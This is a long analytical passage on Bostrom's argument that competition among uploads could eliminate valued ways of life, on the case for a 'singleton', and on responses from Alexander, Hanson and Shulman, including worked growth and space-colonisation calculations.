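Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would strike the right balance between enjoying life now and building up the means to enjoy it later. An economist might question the need to subsidize eudaemonic life, because people who value it can spend their own money on it, and governments do not usually tax investment to make sure that people consume enough today.

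**Property rights may fail.** Fitness-maximisers who became very powerful might rob everyone else, either openly, through a coup or a long series of small assaults, or quietly, by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents might steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain. Even perfect protection for existing property would not cover the *cosmic commons*, the resources in space that nobody yet owns. If those go to whoever arrives first, most will go to the agents who put everything into getting there. In 2002 Bostrom cited a model by Hanson in which selection favours colonisers that use all their resources to send out more colonisers.

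**Values may drift.** The eudaemonic agents who start out with property may change their minds over time, or have descendants who care about other things. If 1% of them turned into fitness-maximisers each generation and nobody turned back, about 37% would be left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500, even if both types multiplied equally fast. Bostrom says that an equally large flow in the opposite direction would have to offset the loss. That would keep their numbers steady, but a smaller rate of return would be enough to prevent extinction. If a quarter of 1% of the fitness-maximisers turned back each generation, the eudaemonic share would settle at 20%, or lower if fitness-maximisers also multiplied faster.

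In a footnote Bostrom suggests *safety pacts* as a defence against drift. Before modifying its mind, an upload would give someone it trusts the power to reverse the change if the result was something its earlier self would not have approved of. It could even appoint a copy of itself as overseer. This seems a good protection for anyone who wants to keep their values, but it would not stop people who want to become fitness-maximisers, since they would choose an overseer who agreed with them.

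**The survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good.** Nobody can be prevented from enjoying a public good, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Suppose a million people each think it worth $100 to know that there will be eudaemonic agents in the distant future, and that a conservation fund could guarantee this for $10 each. Everyone would gain $90 if everyone paid. But if a $10 gift raises the chance of success by only one in a million, its expected benefit to the giver is a hundredth of a cent. People who care only about their own benefit will keep their money, and the fund will fail.

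These failures overlap less than they may seem to. Perfect courts would not stop people's values from changing, and people whose values never changed could still refuse to pay into the fund. Bostrom claims only that the failures give cause to doubt that eudaemonic life would survive, not that they prove it would disappear. All three are familiar reasons for having a government, and a national government might seem able to deal with them.

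### Why one country could not do it alone

A state that taxed fitness-maximisers and subsidised everyone else could stop selection from working against eudaemonic people within its borders. According to Bostrom, selection would then reappear among states. The state in the tax example earns an average of 95 from each upload. A neighbouring state made up entirely of fitness-maximisers earns 100 from each and can put all of it into growth.

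Small differences in growth add up. Suppose two states begin with equal output, and one grows at 5% a year. The other spends about a fifth of what it would have invested on supporting eudaemonic life, and grows at 4%. After *t* years the slower state's share of their joint output is

1.04<sup>*t*</sup> / (1.04<sup>*t*</sup> + 1.05<sup>*t*</sup>).

| Years | Slower state's output (start = 1) | Faster state's output (start = 1) | Slower state's share |
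|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 51 | 132 | 28% |
| 200 | 2,550 | 17,300 | 13% |
| 500 | 330 million | 39 billion | 0.8% |

An economy growing at 5% a year doubles only about 35 times in 500 years. If an economy of uploads doubled every month and the slower state fell behind by the same proportion with each doubling, its share would drop below 1% in about three years instead of five centuries.

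An obvious reply to Bostrom is that the slower state in the table is still fifty times as rich after a century as when it started, and its citizens may not care that their neighbours are richer still. Their relative decline becomes a real loss only if the faster state uses its size against them, perhaps by claiming the unowned resources first or by using force. If each state spent 2% of its output on weapons, the faster one would have nearly seven times the military budget after 200 years. Whether that is enough to conquer a neighbour depends on how hard it is to defend territory, which Bostrom doesn't discuss here. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists a strong advantage for defenders among the things that could in principle stop competitive pressure, along with world government and strong multilateral coordination.

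Bostrom makes one exception, for a state whose policies maximise its total productivity. Such a state would have nothing to fear from rival states, but in that case competition would have favoured its music-lovers anyway, so there would be no disaster to prevent.

He adds that states may act before they fall behind. A government that could foresee the last row of the table might cut its subsidies in the first year, so the effects of selection would appear almost immediately, before any state had overtaken another. This makes the problem more urgent, but the same foresight gives every government a reason to seek an agreement. If both states would rather keep their musicians, and each cuts support only because it fears the other, both could gain by promising not to cut. But in 2002 Bostrom wrote that strategic bargaining might make it impossible to bring every irresponsible state into a treaty,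 even one that would leave all parties better off. He thought that "evolution into oblivion" might call for a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do.

### A detour through war

Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. If property rights broke down and a general war for resources followed, the less efficient type would normally die out. Some eudaemonic agents might stay alive, but only by suppressing everything that made them eudaemonic.

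But eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers could fight on the same side in the war, because, unlike plants and most animals, they can negotiate and form alliances. They might also be able to commit themselves permanently and prove it, which human allies cannot do. An agent could let its partners scan its mind and fix its motives so that it would never betray them. Rival coalitions would compete for uncommitted agents. A eudaemonic agent may be a tenth less productive than a fitness-maximiser, but its help would still be valuable in a close contest, and it could ask for a guarantee of its way of life in return. If its side won, that guarantee would last for ever, because by assumption nobody in the coalition could go back on it.

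This scenario is hopeful by the paper's standards, but Bostrom calls it a costly and risky detour. The parties would spend heavily on weapons and security, and would lose whatever they could have achieved by working together. Many would probably die. He also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon capable of killing everyone, which he admits is a big assumption. The winners would end up in a permanent alliance that enforces basic laws on all its members. That is already a kind of singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

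However, if agents can use commitment technology to bind themselves so reliably during a war, they can presumably do it beforehand, which is a difficulty for Bostrom's argument. Two states that wanted to protect their musicians could fix their own motives, inspect each other and avoid the race. Bostrom could reply that states bound together like this would also be a singleton, but whether that reply is fair depends on what counts as a singleton.

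### What would count as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, takes the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The highest decision-making agency in a singleton must at least be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

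A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a single upload that had made itself powerful enough to rule everyone. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and is almost undetectable in daily life. The 2004 paper adds a stable alliance of leading powers. A singleton might have no central office if every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values.

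One of the stranger possibilities is a self-enforcing moral code, which Bostrom would count as a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world. Suppose the code requires people to give better terms to anyone else who follows it. While only a few people follow it, an outsider loses little by ignoring it. Once most potential trading partners follow it, an outsider loses much more, and people may adopt the code even if they see no merit in it. This works only if followers can tell who else is following.

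Alexander describes a country that runs on much the same principle. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing anybody who refuses, objects or fails to help with the killing. All the citizens hate the rules, but each obeys because the others will. A code can therefore be very stable even if it is bad. A stable code may also be unable to change, and a singleton meant to steer evolution has to adjust its taxes as new types of agent appear. Diffuse singletons therefore look much less promising for that job than a government or a machine.

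None of these arrangements has to impose a single way of life. Bostrom (1998) had already explained on a mailing list that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the idea was more about global efficiency than unity. He added that the hypothesis did not specify what the world would be efficient *for*, so a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

Bostrom defines a singleton broadly, which makes his conclusion easier to defend but removes much of its political content. If a treaty that reliably restrained every power on Earth would count as a singleton, people who favour strong treaties and people who favour world government can both accept his argument. The conclusion still rules out a world in which several powers remain fully independent and eudaemonic life is safe, but it gives no reason to prefer a world state to a sufficiently binding alliance.

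Even the broad version is hard to satisfy across space, because a singleton that sends out colonists may be creating its own future competitors. Its messages could take thousands of years to reach them. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that all descendants must have the same desire. Verification standards would rise as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

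The risk of defection has to fall towards zero fast enough to offset the many opportunities to defect that come with each new generation and a growing number of colonies. Suppose the chance of a defection somewhere is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of getting through *n* generations without one is then 1/(*n* + 1), so a defection is practically certain in the end, even though the risk in each generation falls towards zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the singleton has an even chance of never suffering a defection.

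This proposal also returns to the method that Bostrom rejected as insufficient earlier in the paper. He doubted that anyone could predict how a mind would change as it learned and grew, yet he now needs colonists who stay loyal through all such changes. He might say that a singleton could take its time, and he does suggest that it postpone large-scale colonisation until it has the necessary technology. By contrast, competing powers could not risk waiting. Even so, a singleton in space would have to solve much the same problem of stable values that made a singleton seem necessary.

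### Moloch and the Gardener

Alexander's essay, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it would prefer another. His basic idea is the *multipolar trap*, in which people competing for something get an opportunity to do better by sacrificing some other value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is roughly the same as before, but they have all lost the value they sacrificed.

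One of his examples comes close to Bostrom's second scenario. Rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend much of their time making art. They multiply until food is scarce. A sect that gives up art to search for food loses fewer of its young in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Other examples involve no reproduction. Countries in an arms race buy missiles with money they would all prefer to spend on schools. Parents take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and when every family has done so, they end up with the same houses and less time at home.

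These traps extend the argument well beyond uploads. Bostrom's argument is mostly about types of agent that replace other types, with anticipation as a way of speeding things up. In many of Alexander's cases nobody needs to die out, because people respond to competition by changing how they behave. He also says more about why the world is not already as bad as his argument seems to imply. He gives four reasons:

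- People sometimes have more resources than they need, so they can afford to be inefficient.
- Physical limits restrain cruelty and overwork. A slave who never slept would get little done.
- Some competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee grower has to please customers and attract workers.
- People can coordinate, through governments but also through customs, guilds, religions and friendships.

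Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, leaving only coordination. Fast copying would use up spare resources, drugs and machines would overcome the body's limits, and robots would end the grower's need for workers. A small community that tried to protect itself would face the same choice as Bostrom's eudaemonic state. It could lose to its rivals, become like them, or spend more and more of its wealth on keeping them out. Alexander concludes that the only escape is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe, who would protect human values and permanently suppress competition that threatened them.

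The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, in an essay on the wish to control the future, that Alexander's Gardener is a singleton, and he finds the rhetoric of Bostrom's 2004 paper extremely similar to Alexander's. But Alexander is more confident than Bostrom, who says that a singleton is necessary *if* the default is dystopian. Alexander says that without an extraordinary effort we will lose everything we value. He is also more specific, putting his hope in a superintelligent machine that shares human values, where Bostrom leaves the singleton's constitution open. Alexander also rules out the milder ending in which eudaemonic agents keep a small reserve, saying that the rats racing to fill the island do not set aside a corner for artists.

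Alexander's preference for a machine makes sense within his argument. He says that a monarch stands outside all competition and so escapes the incentives that trap everyone else. Real monarchs depend on generals and officials, who can replace them, so they have to keep competing for support. A machine that needed no supporters would come closer to the position he describes. Bostrom addresses this problem by requiring a singleton to regulate its own internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. A human government would find that requirement very hard to meet.

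Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that assuming they are only 95% selfish would help a great deal. The conservation fund offers one test of this. A $10 gift produced an expected benefit of a hundredth of a cent for each of a million people, or $100 in all. Someone who gave strangers' benefits 5% of the weight of their own would value the gift at about $5, less than it cost. If each person valued the survival of eudaemonic life at $300 instead of $100, the same person would value the gift at about $15 and would give. A little concern for strangers can therefore be enough to justify a gift when millions of people benefit. But generosity also uses up resources, so in a population that copies itself quickly, the generous may lose ground for the same reason as the music-lovers.

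Carlsmith thinks that to assess Alexander's story, we would need to know how uncompetitive goodness is, even in the limit, and how much coordination to expect from minds more intelligent than ours. The same questions apply to Bostrom's argument for a singleton. It is much stronger if a good life reduces a society's growth by a fifth than if it barely reduces it, and stronger still if independent powers cannot make lasting promises.

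## Hanson's case for accepting competition and changed descendants

Robin Hanson agrees with much of the forecast that worries Bostrom. He too thinks that modern comfort depends on unusual conditions, that free copying would push wages down towards subsistence, and that competition would change the minds that compete. But he thinks the resulting lives could well be worth living, and he doubts that an authority strong enough to prevent them would use its power well.

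### The dream time

Hanson calls the present a "dream time", a phrase he introduced in his essay *This Is the Dream Time* (2009) and returned to some fifteen years later in *dreamtime drift*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that quotes the essay at length. He thinks our distant ancestors and distant descendants have more in common with each other than with us. Both live in fragmented worlds where growth is slow, incomes are close to subsistence, and people behave more or less as selection favours. We live between them in a short burst of discovery, with an economy and culture that span the globe.

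Simple arithmetic supports the claim that the burst is short. An economy that doubled every twenty years would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>150</sup> in ten thousand years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People began to farm roughly ten thousand years ago, so growth at modern rates can only be a brief part of human history. Once economic growth slows, even modest population growth can catch up with it.

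Hanson expects our descendants to be most struck by how wrong we can be without suffering for it. A peasant who plants by a false theory of the seasons may starve, but an office worker can believe almost anything about the cosmos and live comfortably to eighty. Hanson says that "consequential delusions" dominate our lives, and he includes among them both false beliefs and values that don't help people reproduce. One of his examples is that richer nations have fewer children, while groups such as the Hutterites grow much faster.

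Bostrom describes these same facts as an evolutionary disequilibrium, and worries about what will happen to the things we value when it ends. Hanson is more inclined to treat the values themselves as mistakes whose consequences our wealth has so far spared us. But a preference for two children isn't false in the way a factual theory can be. A couple who want two children and have two have made no error, even if their Hutterite neighbors have nine. Hanson's essay gives good reasons to think our values may not last, but it doesn't settle whether they are worth keeping.

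Hanson has also asked how people today might still influence these slowly changing, well-adapted descendants, and he listed seven lasting legacies, including technical standards. Leaving behind a system of measurement is much less ambitious than deciding which traits can spread in the future.

### Life as an em

*The Age of Em* contains Hanson's most detailed picture of a society close to what selection favours. He presents it as a forecast and says readers may dislike what he describes. Typical ems run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as roughly one to two thousand years.

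Ems earn little more than the cost of their hardware and spend most of their waking hours at work. When a job takes only a few hours, an em can make a copy of itself, which Hanson calls a "spur", to do it. The spur reports the result, then either ends or retires to a much slower speed. Slow retirement is cheap because the cost of running a mind falls roughly in proportion to its speed. Running a retiree at human speed for about six weeks costs the same as running a typical em for one hour, and both get the same amount of experience.

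Hanson gives several reasons for thinking such lives worth living. Most people before the industrial era lived near subsistence, and few of us would say it would have been better if they had never been born. Em poverty would also be milder, because ems need not suffer hunger or disease, and pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a mind. Employers would favour people who like their work. Hanson also suggests that an em might see the end of a spur, a short-lived copy, as something like forgetting an evening, because another copy carries on with almost all the same memories.

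The comparison with forgetting is the weakest of these reasons. Someone who forgets an evening wakes up the next morning, but a spur never wakes up, and the em that does wake up never did the job. The spur loses only its memories of an afternoon if survival just requires that someone with nearly all the same memories and character lives on. But if each copy is a separate person, the em economy ends an enormous number of lives every day. Ems who believe that each copy is a separate person will presumably refuse to make spurs and will find less work, so most ems may come to believe that they survive as other copies, whether or not it is true.

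Hanson has suggested how a society might encourage that view. In *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010), reprinted in his online essay collection *Our Past*, he describes how religion, honour and politeness helped farming push people into habits that foragers would have found unnatural. He thinks similar methods might get our descendants to adapt to even stranger conditions. Religious ems, for instance, might more easily accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves became available. Their low incomes might also make it easier to enforce norms through fear, as he thinks poverty did among farmers.

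If a religion spreads among ems because it reconciles them to deletion, their calm is poor evidence that deletion does them no harm. Hanson could reply that our horror of death is no better evidence, since ancestors who feared death left more children. That seems right, so neither attitude can show whether deletion harms ems. His comparison with the poor of the past is a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on ems being right about what counts as survival.

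### What selection would make people want

An em starts out with a human's desires. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicted that after enough further evolution, our descendants would know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants.

The cruder motives that evolution gave humans stopped reliably producing large families once contraception arrived. A mind that directly wanted descendants would have seen at once that contraception works against that goal. The faster conditions change, the greater the advantage of wanting descendants directly, because a creature with cruder motives has to wait for selection to correct them.

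Such a mind would still need an attitude to risk. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to triple a family's size or cut it to a fifth. If each member of a large family takes the gamble separately, the good and bad luck average out, and the family grows by about 60% in a generation. If one coin toss each generation decides the result for everyone, two generations typically bring one win and one loss, which leaves the family at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size. In the long run, selection therefore favours minds that take risks separately but avoid staking the whole family on one event. These descendants might be more careful about shared disasters than we are, but they would value music only if it helped them multiply.

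In the Overcoming Bias post *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly withdrew his prediction. He still thinks it makes sense for an agent to know, somewhere inside itself, that it wants long-term evolutionary influence. But he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose main job is to make a good impression on other people. The values it announces show which allies the agent supports and what its group holds sacred. Since agents belong to different coalitions, it helps them to announce different values. Hanson concludes that the values we should expect to see in our descendants are closer to our present ones than he had thought.

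This is only partly reassuring, because it concerns what the descendants would profess and perhaps sincerely feel. Other parts of their minds would still direct their behaviour towards growth. Hanson adds that the gap between professed values and decisions has to shrink when others can monitor the decisions more closely. Bostrom suggests that auditors might one day inspect minds directly. If they could, agents that secretly cared only about growth would struggle to pass as art lovers and would have less incentive to try. Hanson's revised prediction is therefore most plausible for minds that can still hide their motives.

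### Deals in place of control

Hanson argues against central control starting from the fact that earlier generations did not control the future either. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that people who reach old age find their culture has changed, apparently even in its deepest values. Competition has produced larger changes over longer periods. Assadi cites the rise of agriculture as a momentous change that nobody chose.

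Foragers who foresaw farming would have had good reasons to stop it. Hanson says farmers worked harder at duller jobs, obeyed more rules and accepted more hierarchy. But if the foragers had stopped it, the modern world would never have existed. Anyone who is glad that the foragers couldn't decide our values needs to explain why we should be allowed to decide our descendants' values.

Our approval of past changes may be weak evidence that they were improvements, because we judge them by the values that won. A population of contented workaholics could approve of the disappearance of music in the same way, so each generation's approval of its own values doesn't show that the next change will be an improvement. The comparison with our ancestors also assumes that our successors will be conscious. It gives us a reason to respect the wishes of descendants who disagree with us, but an economy of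 unconscious modules would contain nobody with wishes to respect.

In the interview *Modern Meditations* (The Generalist, 2025), Hanson says he sees no objective way to agree on which morals are right. He would rather the parties looked for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of arrangements in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose some humans own a park worth 10 to them, and a firm run by ems would pay up to 30 for the land. A sale at 20 leaves each side 10 better off, and neither has to convince the other about the value of parks.

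Property rights and contracts can therefore let very different minds live together fairly easily. Courts need to know only who owns what and who promised what, whereas an authority that taxes some ways of life and subsidises others must first decide which ones deserve support. This gives property rights and contracts an advantage over Bostrom's scheme, in which officials might have to work out which minds are conscious.

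But trade helps only those who have something to trade. If the humans sell the park and later run out of money, they will have nowhere to live, even if each sale was fair. People who might exist in the distant future can't bid for resources now. Contracts also depend on courts that the stronger party can't ignore, and on someone having assigned the property, which nobody has done for most of space. Hanson's approach seems well suited to disputes between neighbours under a common legal system, but less clearly suited to disputes between independent powers.

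In the Overcoming Bias post *Staying Like Foragers*, he also says that modern societies have consistently and greatly over-regulated new powers they fear, including capitalist firms, nuclear technology, genetic engineering and AI. He traces the urge to restrain such powers back to foragers. If he is right, we should expect a global authority to ban too much. But governments can overreact to real dangers, so this record is weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody intervened.

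Hanson accepts collective decisions in principle, and part of his objection to central control is to the institutions that would exercise it now. He invented *futarchy*, a system in which voters decide what outcomes they want and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. If the markets clearly predict that a policy will raise national welfare, it becomes law. He told The Generalist that a health agency in India and a crypto organisation called MetaDAO had been trying the idea. According to a passage from Overcoming Bias, organisations that governed themselves this well could grow larger, and a world government might even become possible.

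### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent work makes competition seem both more necessary and more frightening. He told The Generalist that human culture improves by natural selection, and that this requires wide variation between cultures, strong selection among them and little random change within each. He thinks the world of the 1700s met these conditions. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them conservative, and war, famine and poverty eliminated cultures whose customs worked badly.

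Those cultures have since merged into nations and then into something close to a single world culture. Wealth protects people from the results of bad customs, and people admire those who change the culture. Hanson calls the outcome *cultural drift*, in which customs and values change quickly without selection to keep them useful. He regards low fertility as an obvious example.

A simple calculation shows why he worries about the number of cultures. Suppose each culture has a 10% chance per generation of adopting a ruinous custom. With a thousand separate cultures, about a hundred fail in the first generation and the others can take over their land. A single culture's chance of lasting ten generations is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The calculation assumes that a culture can't notice and reverse its mistake, but a wealthy society with good statistics may be better able to do so than a peasant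 village.

In the 2024 post, Hanson says his position on the dream time was close to this one but missed part of it. He had noticed that variety and selection pressure had fallen, but not that culture was changing faster from within. He also hadn't thought much about how hard and painful it might be to restore selection pressure.

He now expects our civilisation to peak soon and then fall. He compares it with ancient Greece and Rome, where he says wealth and population also boomed before fertility fell and decay set in. Two ancient cases are weak evidence for a forecast about the whole world, especially since historians have proposed many other causes for the fall of Rome. Low fertility itself is easier to observe. Hanson expects groups like the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, to inherit the world. The Amish of North America number roughly 400,000. If they doubled every twenty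 years, they would outnumber the world's present population in less than 300 years, provided they found enough land and their children kept the faith.

Hanson welcomes this only with reservations. He sees a chance to save much of our present civilisation, but thinks it would take substantial compromise. He wrote in a summary of a post called *Directed Culture Trials* that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

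This brings Hanson closer to Bostrom than his earlier writing did, because both now want people to influence selection deliberately. Bostrom would change the environment so that the ways of life we value become fit, while Hanson would change our culture so that it becomes fit enough to survive, accepting that we will have to give up some of its values.

Hanson and Bostrom still differ over global unity. If the trouble comes from having too few independent cultures, a singleton could make it worse, and Hanson expects a world government to decay because it would have no rivals. Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to contain many different cultures. But the singleton would get the benefit Hanson wants from them only if it let some fail and then resisted the temptation to make the successful ones alike.

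### Inevitable, acceptable or better

Three claims are easy to conflate but need separate arguments: that competition will produce very different descendants, that we should accept them, and that they would be better than any alternative.

In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson doesn't call the outcome inevitable, but says what to expect in the long run "if our interactions remain competitive". Limits to growth don't make it inevitable either, because a society that stopped growing could stay rich for as long as it kept its population down. Bostrom would say that only a singleton could enforce a population limit everywhere, and Hanson may be right that nobody will manage to create a singleton. In the interview, Hanson expects people to fragment again once they spread to other stars, because their civilisations won't be able to communicate quickly. That makes permanent control harder, but it doesn't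 show that control is impossible before they leave.

Even if the outcome were certain, it might still be terrible. Bostrom's example of the plague refutes the view that the fittest deserve to inherit the world. Hanson doesn't quite hold that view, but he does say that morals can be adaptive, in that cultures which adopt them win, and that in this respect they aren't arbitrary. Since he denies there is an objective way to agree on the right values, he can't call the winners' values right just because they won. He also doesn't accept every winner himself, since he wants to save some things from the descendants of the Amish.

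The plague does not refute Hanson's defence of em lives, which never relied on fitness. If the plague left behind a species of intelligent, contented creatures, the deaths of the mammals would still be a catastrophe, but the world afterwards would no longer seem worthless, because the creatures would have good lives. He makes this kind of argument when he points out that ems could avoid hunger and enjoy their work.

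Calling these creatures our descendants is a weaker reason to accept them than it may seem. A commenter on *More On Evolved Values* objected that nobody would be happy to have a million children if the children were mindless frogs. Wanting descendants requires some idea of what should count as a descendant, and that idea is a value beyond reproduction. If anything that owed its existence to us counted, a plague that escaped from a laboratory would be our descendant too. Parents who accept that their children will have different values usually assume that the children will be people.

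A life worth living is also a low standard for judging a whole world. A trillion ems whose lives have a value of 2 each would have twice the total welfare of ten billion people whose lives have a value of 100 each, but each em would have only a fiftieth as much as each person. Someone who adds up welfare will prefer the em world, but someone who cares more about how well each life goes may think it a disaster, even while agreeing with Hanson that no em would have been better off never existing.

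The case for the em world depends on what it is compared with. Hanson tends to compare it with control by governments that make mistakes, while Bostrom tends to compare it with a singleton that works as intended. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and the unguided one 40, and that an attempt at global control produces a future worth 90 if it works and 0 if it ends in tyranny. Control is then the better choice only if its chance of working is above 40/90, or about 44%. If the unguided future is worth only 4, a 5% chance is enough.

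Two people who think equally poorly of governments could therefore still disagree about whether to attempt control, because they differ on how good life would be without it. If Hanson is right about ems, the threshold could be high for as long as their era lasts, but that may be only a year or two of calendar time. His reasons for thinking ems' lives worth living also depend on their remaining conscious and recognisably human, so those reasons would not apply to the Mindless Outsourcers, who might succeed the ems.

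## Whether agents with other goals must lose to pure growth-seekers

The music-loving upload in Bostrom's scenario would not fall behind if it put off music until the competition was over. Until then, it would behave exactly like a fitness-maximiser, even though its final goal was different. Bostrom's argument assumes that caring about anything besides growth is a lasting handicap, but this is much less obvious for an agent that can wait, at least if the competition ever ends.

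Space settlement is a good test of the assumption because researchers have modelled it in some detail and nearly all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tries to predict how a civilisation would spread between the stars, without knowing what its members want. He pictures space as a desert dotted with "oases", such as stars. A "seed" crosses the desert, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The colony then uses the resources there to launch more seeds.

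Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonies choose their own strategies and have values that differ or change enough for almost every strategy to be tried. If these conditions last long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those with the highest average speed, because slower ones will have fallen behind.

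Colonies at the edge end up spending everything they gather on speed. In a slightly simplified form of Hanson's model, a lineage grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources a colony has gathered by the time it launches its seeds, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony has gathered a million units, a seed costs one unit, and one seed in a thousand survives. Then *G* is 1,000. If the colony switches to faster seeds that cost a hundred times as much, and only one in ten thousand survives, *G* falls to 1. Its lineage no longer grows, but it pulls ahead of every lineage that kept the cheap, slow seeds.

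Any lineage with surplus growth can be overtaken by one that uses that surplus to move faster. At a stable frontier, *G* is therefore exactly 1, so a colony uses up everything it has gathered to place an average of one successor at a new oasis.

The same reasoning applies to making seeds sturdier. If one plain seed in a trillion survives, and the danger is the same all along the route, then halving the danger raises the odds to one in a million. Hanson concludes that a million sturdier seeds are worth as much as a trillion plain ones, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each sturdier one.

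Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences will hurry to catch up rather than settle and build something lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources even if colonists once came this way. In a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, astronomers found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Collecting most of a star's light may take too long for colonists who are racing each other.

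So even in Hanson's model, the first wave of colonists leaves many resources behind, and slower colonists with other aims might use them. He says that neglecting such colonists is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would cover about half as much space in the same time, because 0.79<sup>3</sup> is about 0.49. A star can shine for billions of years, so the resources left behind might be worth more to patient settlers than the quickly used ones were to the first wave.

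### The hardscrapple frontier

About ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how people at such a frontier might live a million years from now. ("Hardscrapple" here means tough and without luxuries.) Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants, which he considered very good for a forecast so far ahead.

His colonists devote little to anything that doesn't speed up their growth or travel. Their lives are as hard as those of most wild animals, although he thinks they could still find happiness and nobility in them. He says much less about their minds, which might be far larger or smaller than ours, or broken into millions of parts. He says he is neither praising this world nor warning against it.

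He also explains when it would become too late to prevent the race. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send larger and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks away. Once its growth slows, the pursuers have no better ships than the people they are chasing, so a long head start is hard to make up. A strong and stable central government could keep colonisation slow by making sure that all colonists had nearly the same character and policed their neighbours, but it would have to be in place before a varied group of fast colonists got away. This supports Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton should put off large-scale colonisation until it can bind the colonists.

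However, selection at the frontier acts on what colonists do, regardless of their motives, so a colonist who values speed for its own sake and one who wants to fill distant galaxies with concert halls may launch identical seeds on the same day.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman used this point in a 2012 reply to Hanson's model. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible, and produce little welfare or even cause suffering. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available and only then start using resources for welfare.

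The Eudaimonians' other goals would slow them slightly, since their probes have to carry instructions about what to do after the race. But any self-copying probe needs maps of the sky, a vast store of technical knowledge and an artificial intelligence to run it. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might increase the data by one part in a billion. Engines, shielding and factories could weigh far more than the data storage, so the extra load might slow the journey by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days' travel, in the time the Locusts travelled ten billion light years.

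Whether four days matters depends on how close together the rivals start. Suppose the two civilisations are *s* light years apart and launch at the same moment at almost the speed of light, and that the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction *d*. By the time they have travelled *D* light years, they are *dD* light years behind. They still arrive first at targets that are closer to their own home than to the Locusts' by more than that. If *D* is much larger than *s*, and targets lie evenly in all directions, their share of the targets at distance *D* is about

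(1 − *dD*/*s*) / 2,

or nothing once *dD* is larger than *s*. The table takes the two homes to be 10 light years apart and looks at targets 10 billion light years away. It is an illustration, and it ignores luck and the expansion of the universe.

| Speed penalty (*d*) | Lag at 10 billion light years | Slower side's share at that distance | Its share of all the space out to there |
|---|---|---|---|
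| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 4 days | 49.95% | 49.96% |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1 year | 45% | 46% |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10 years | 0 | 12.5% |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 100 years | 0 | 0.01% |

Shulman's argument therefore works only if *d* is well below *s*/*D*, which in this example is one in a billion. His guess of a trillionth is a thousand times smaller. Even if *d* were a hundred times larger than he guesses, the Eudaimonians would still get 45% of the most distant targets.

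The condition also shows why he needs the race to be finite. If there were unclaimed galaxies without end, *D* could grow without limit, and any penalty, however small, would eventually leave the slower side with almost nothing. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for anyone to reach. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts that limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years, even for a probe travelling at the speed of light. At that distance, a penalty of one in ten billion would leave the Eudaimonians with 42% of the targets.

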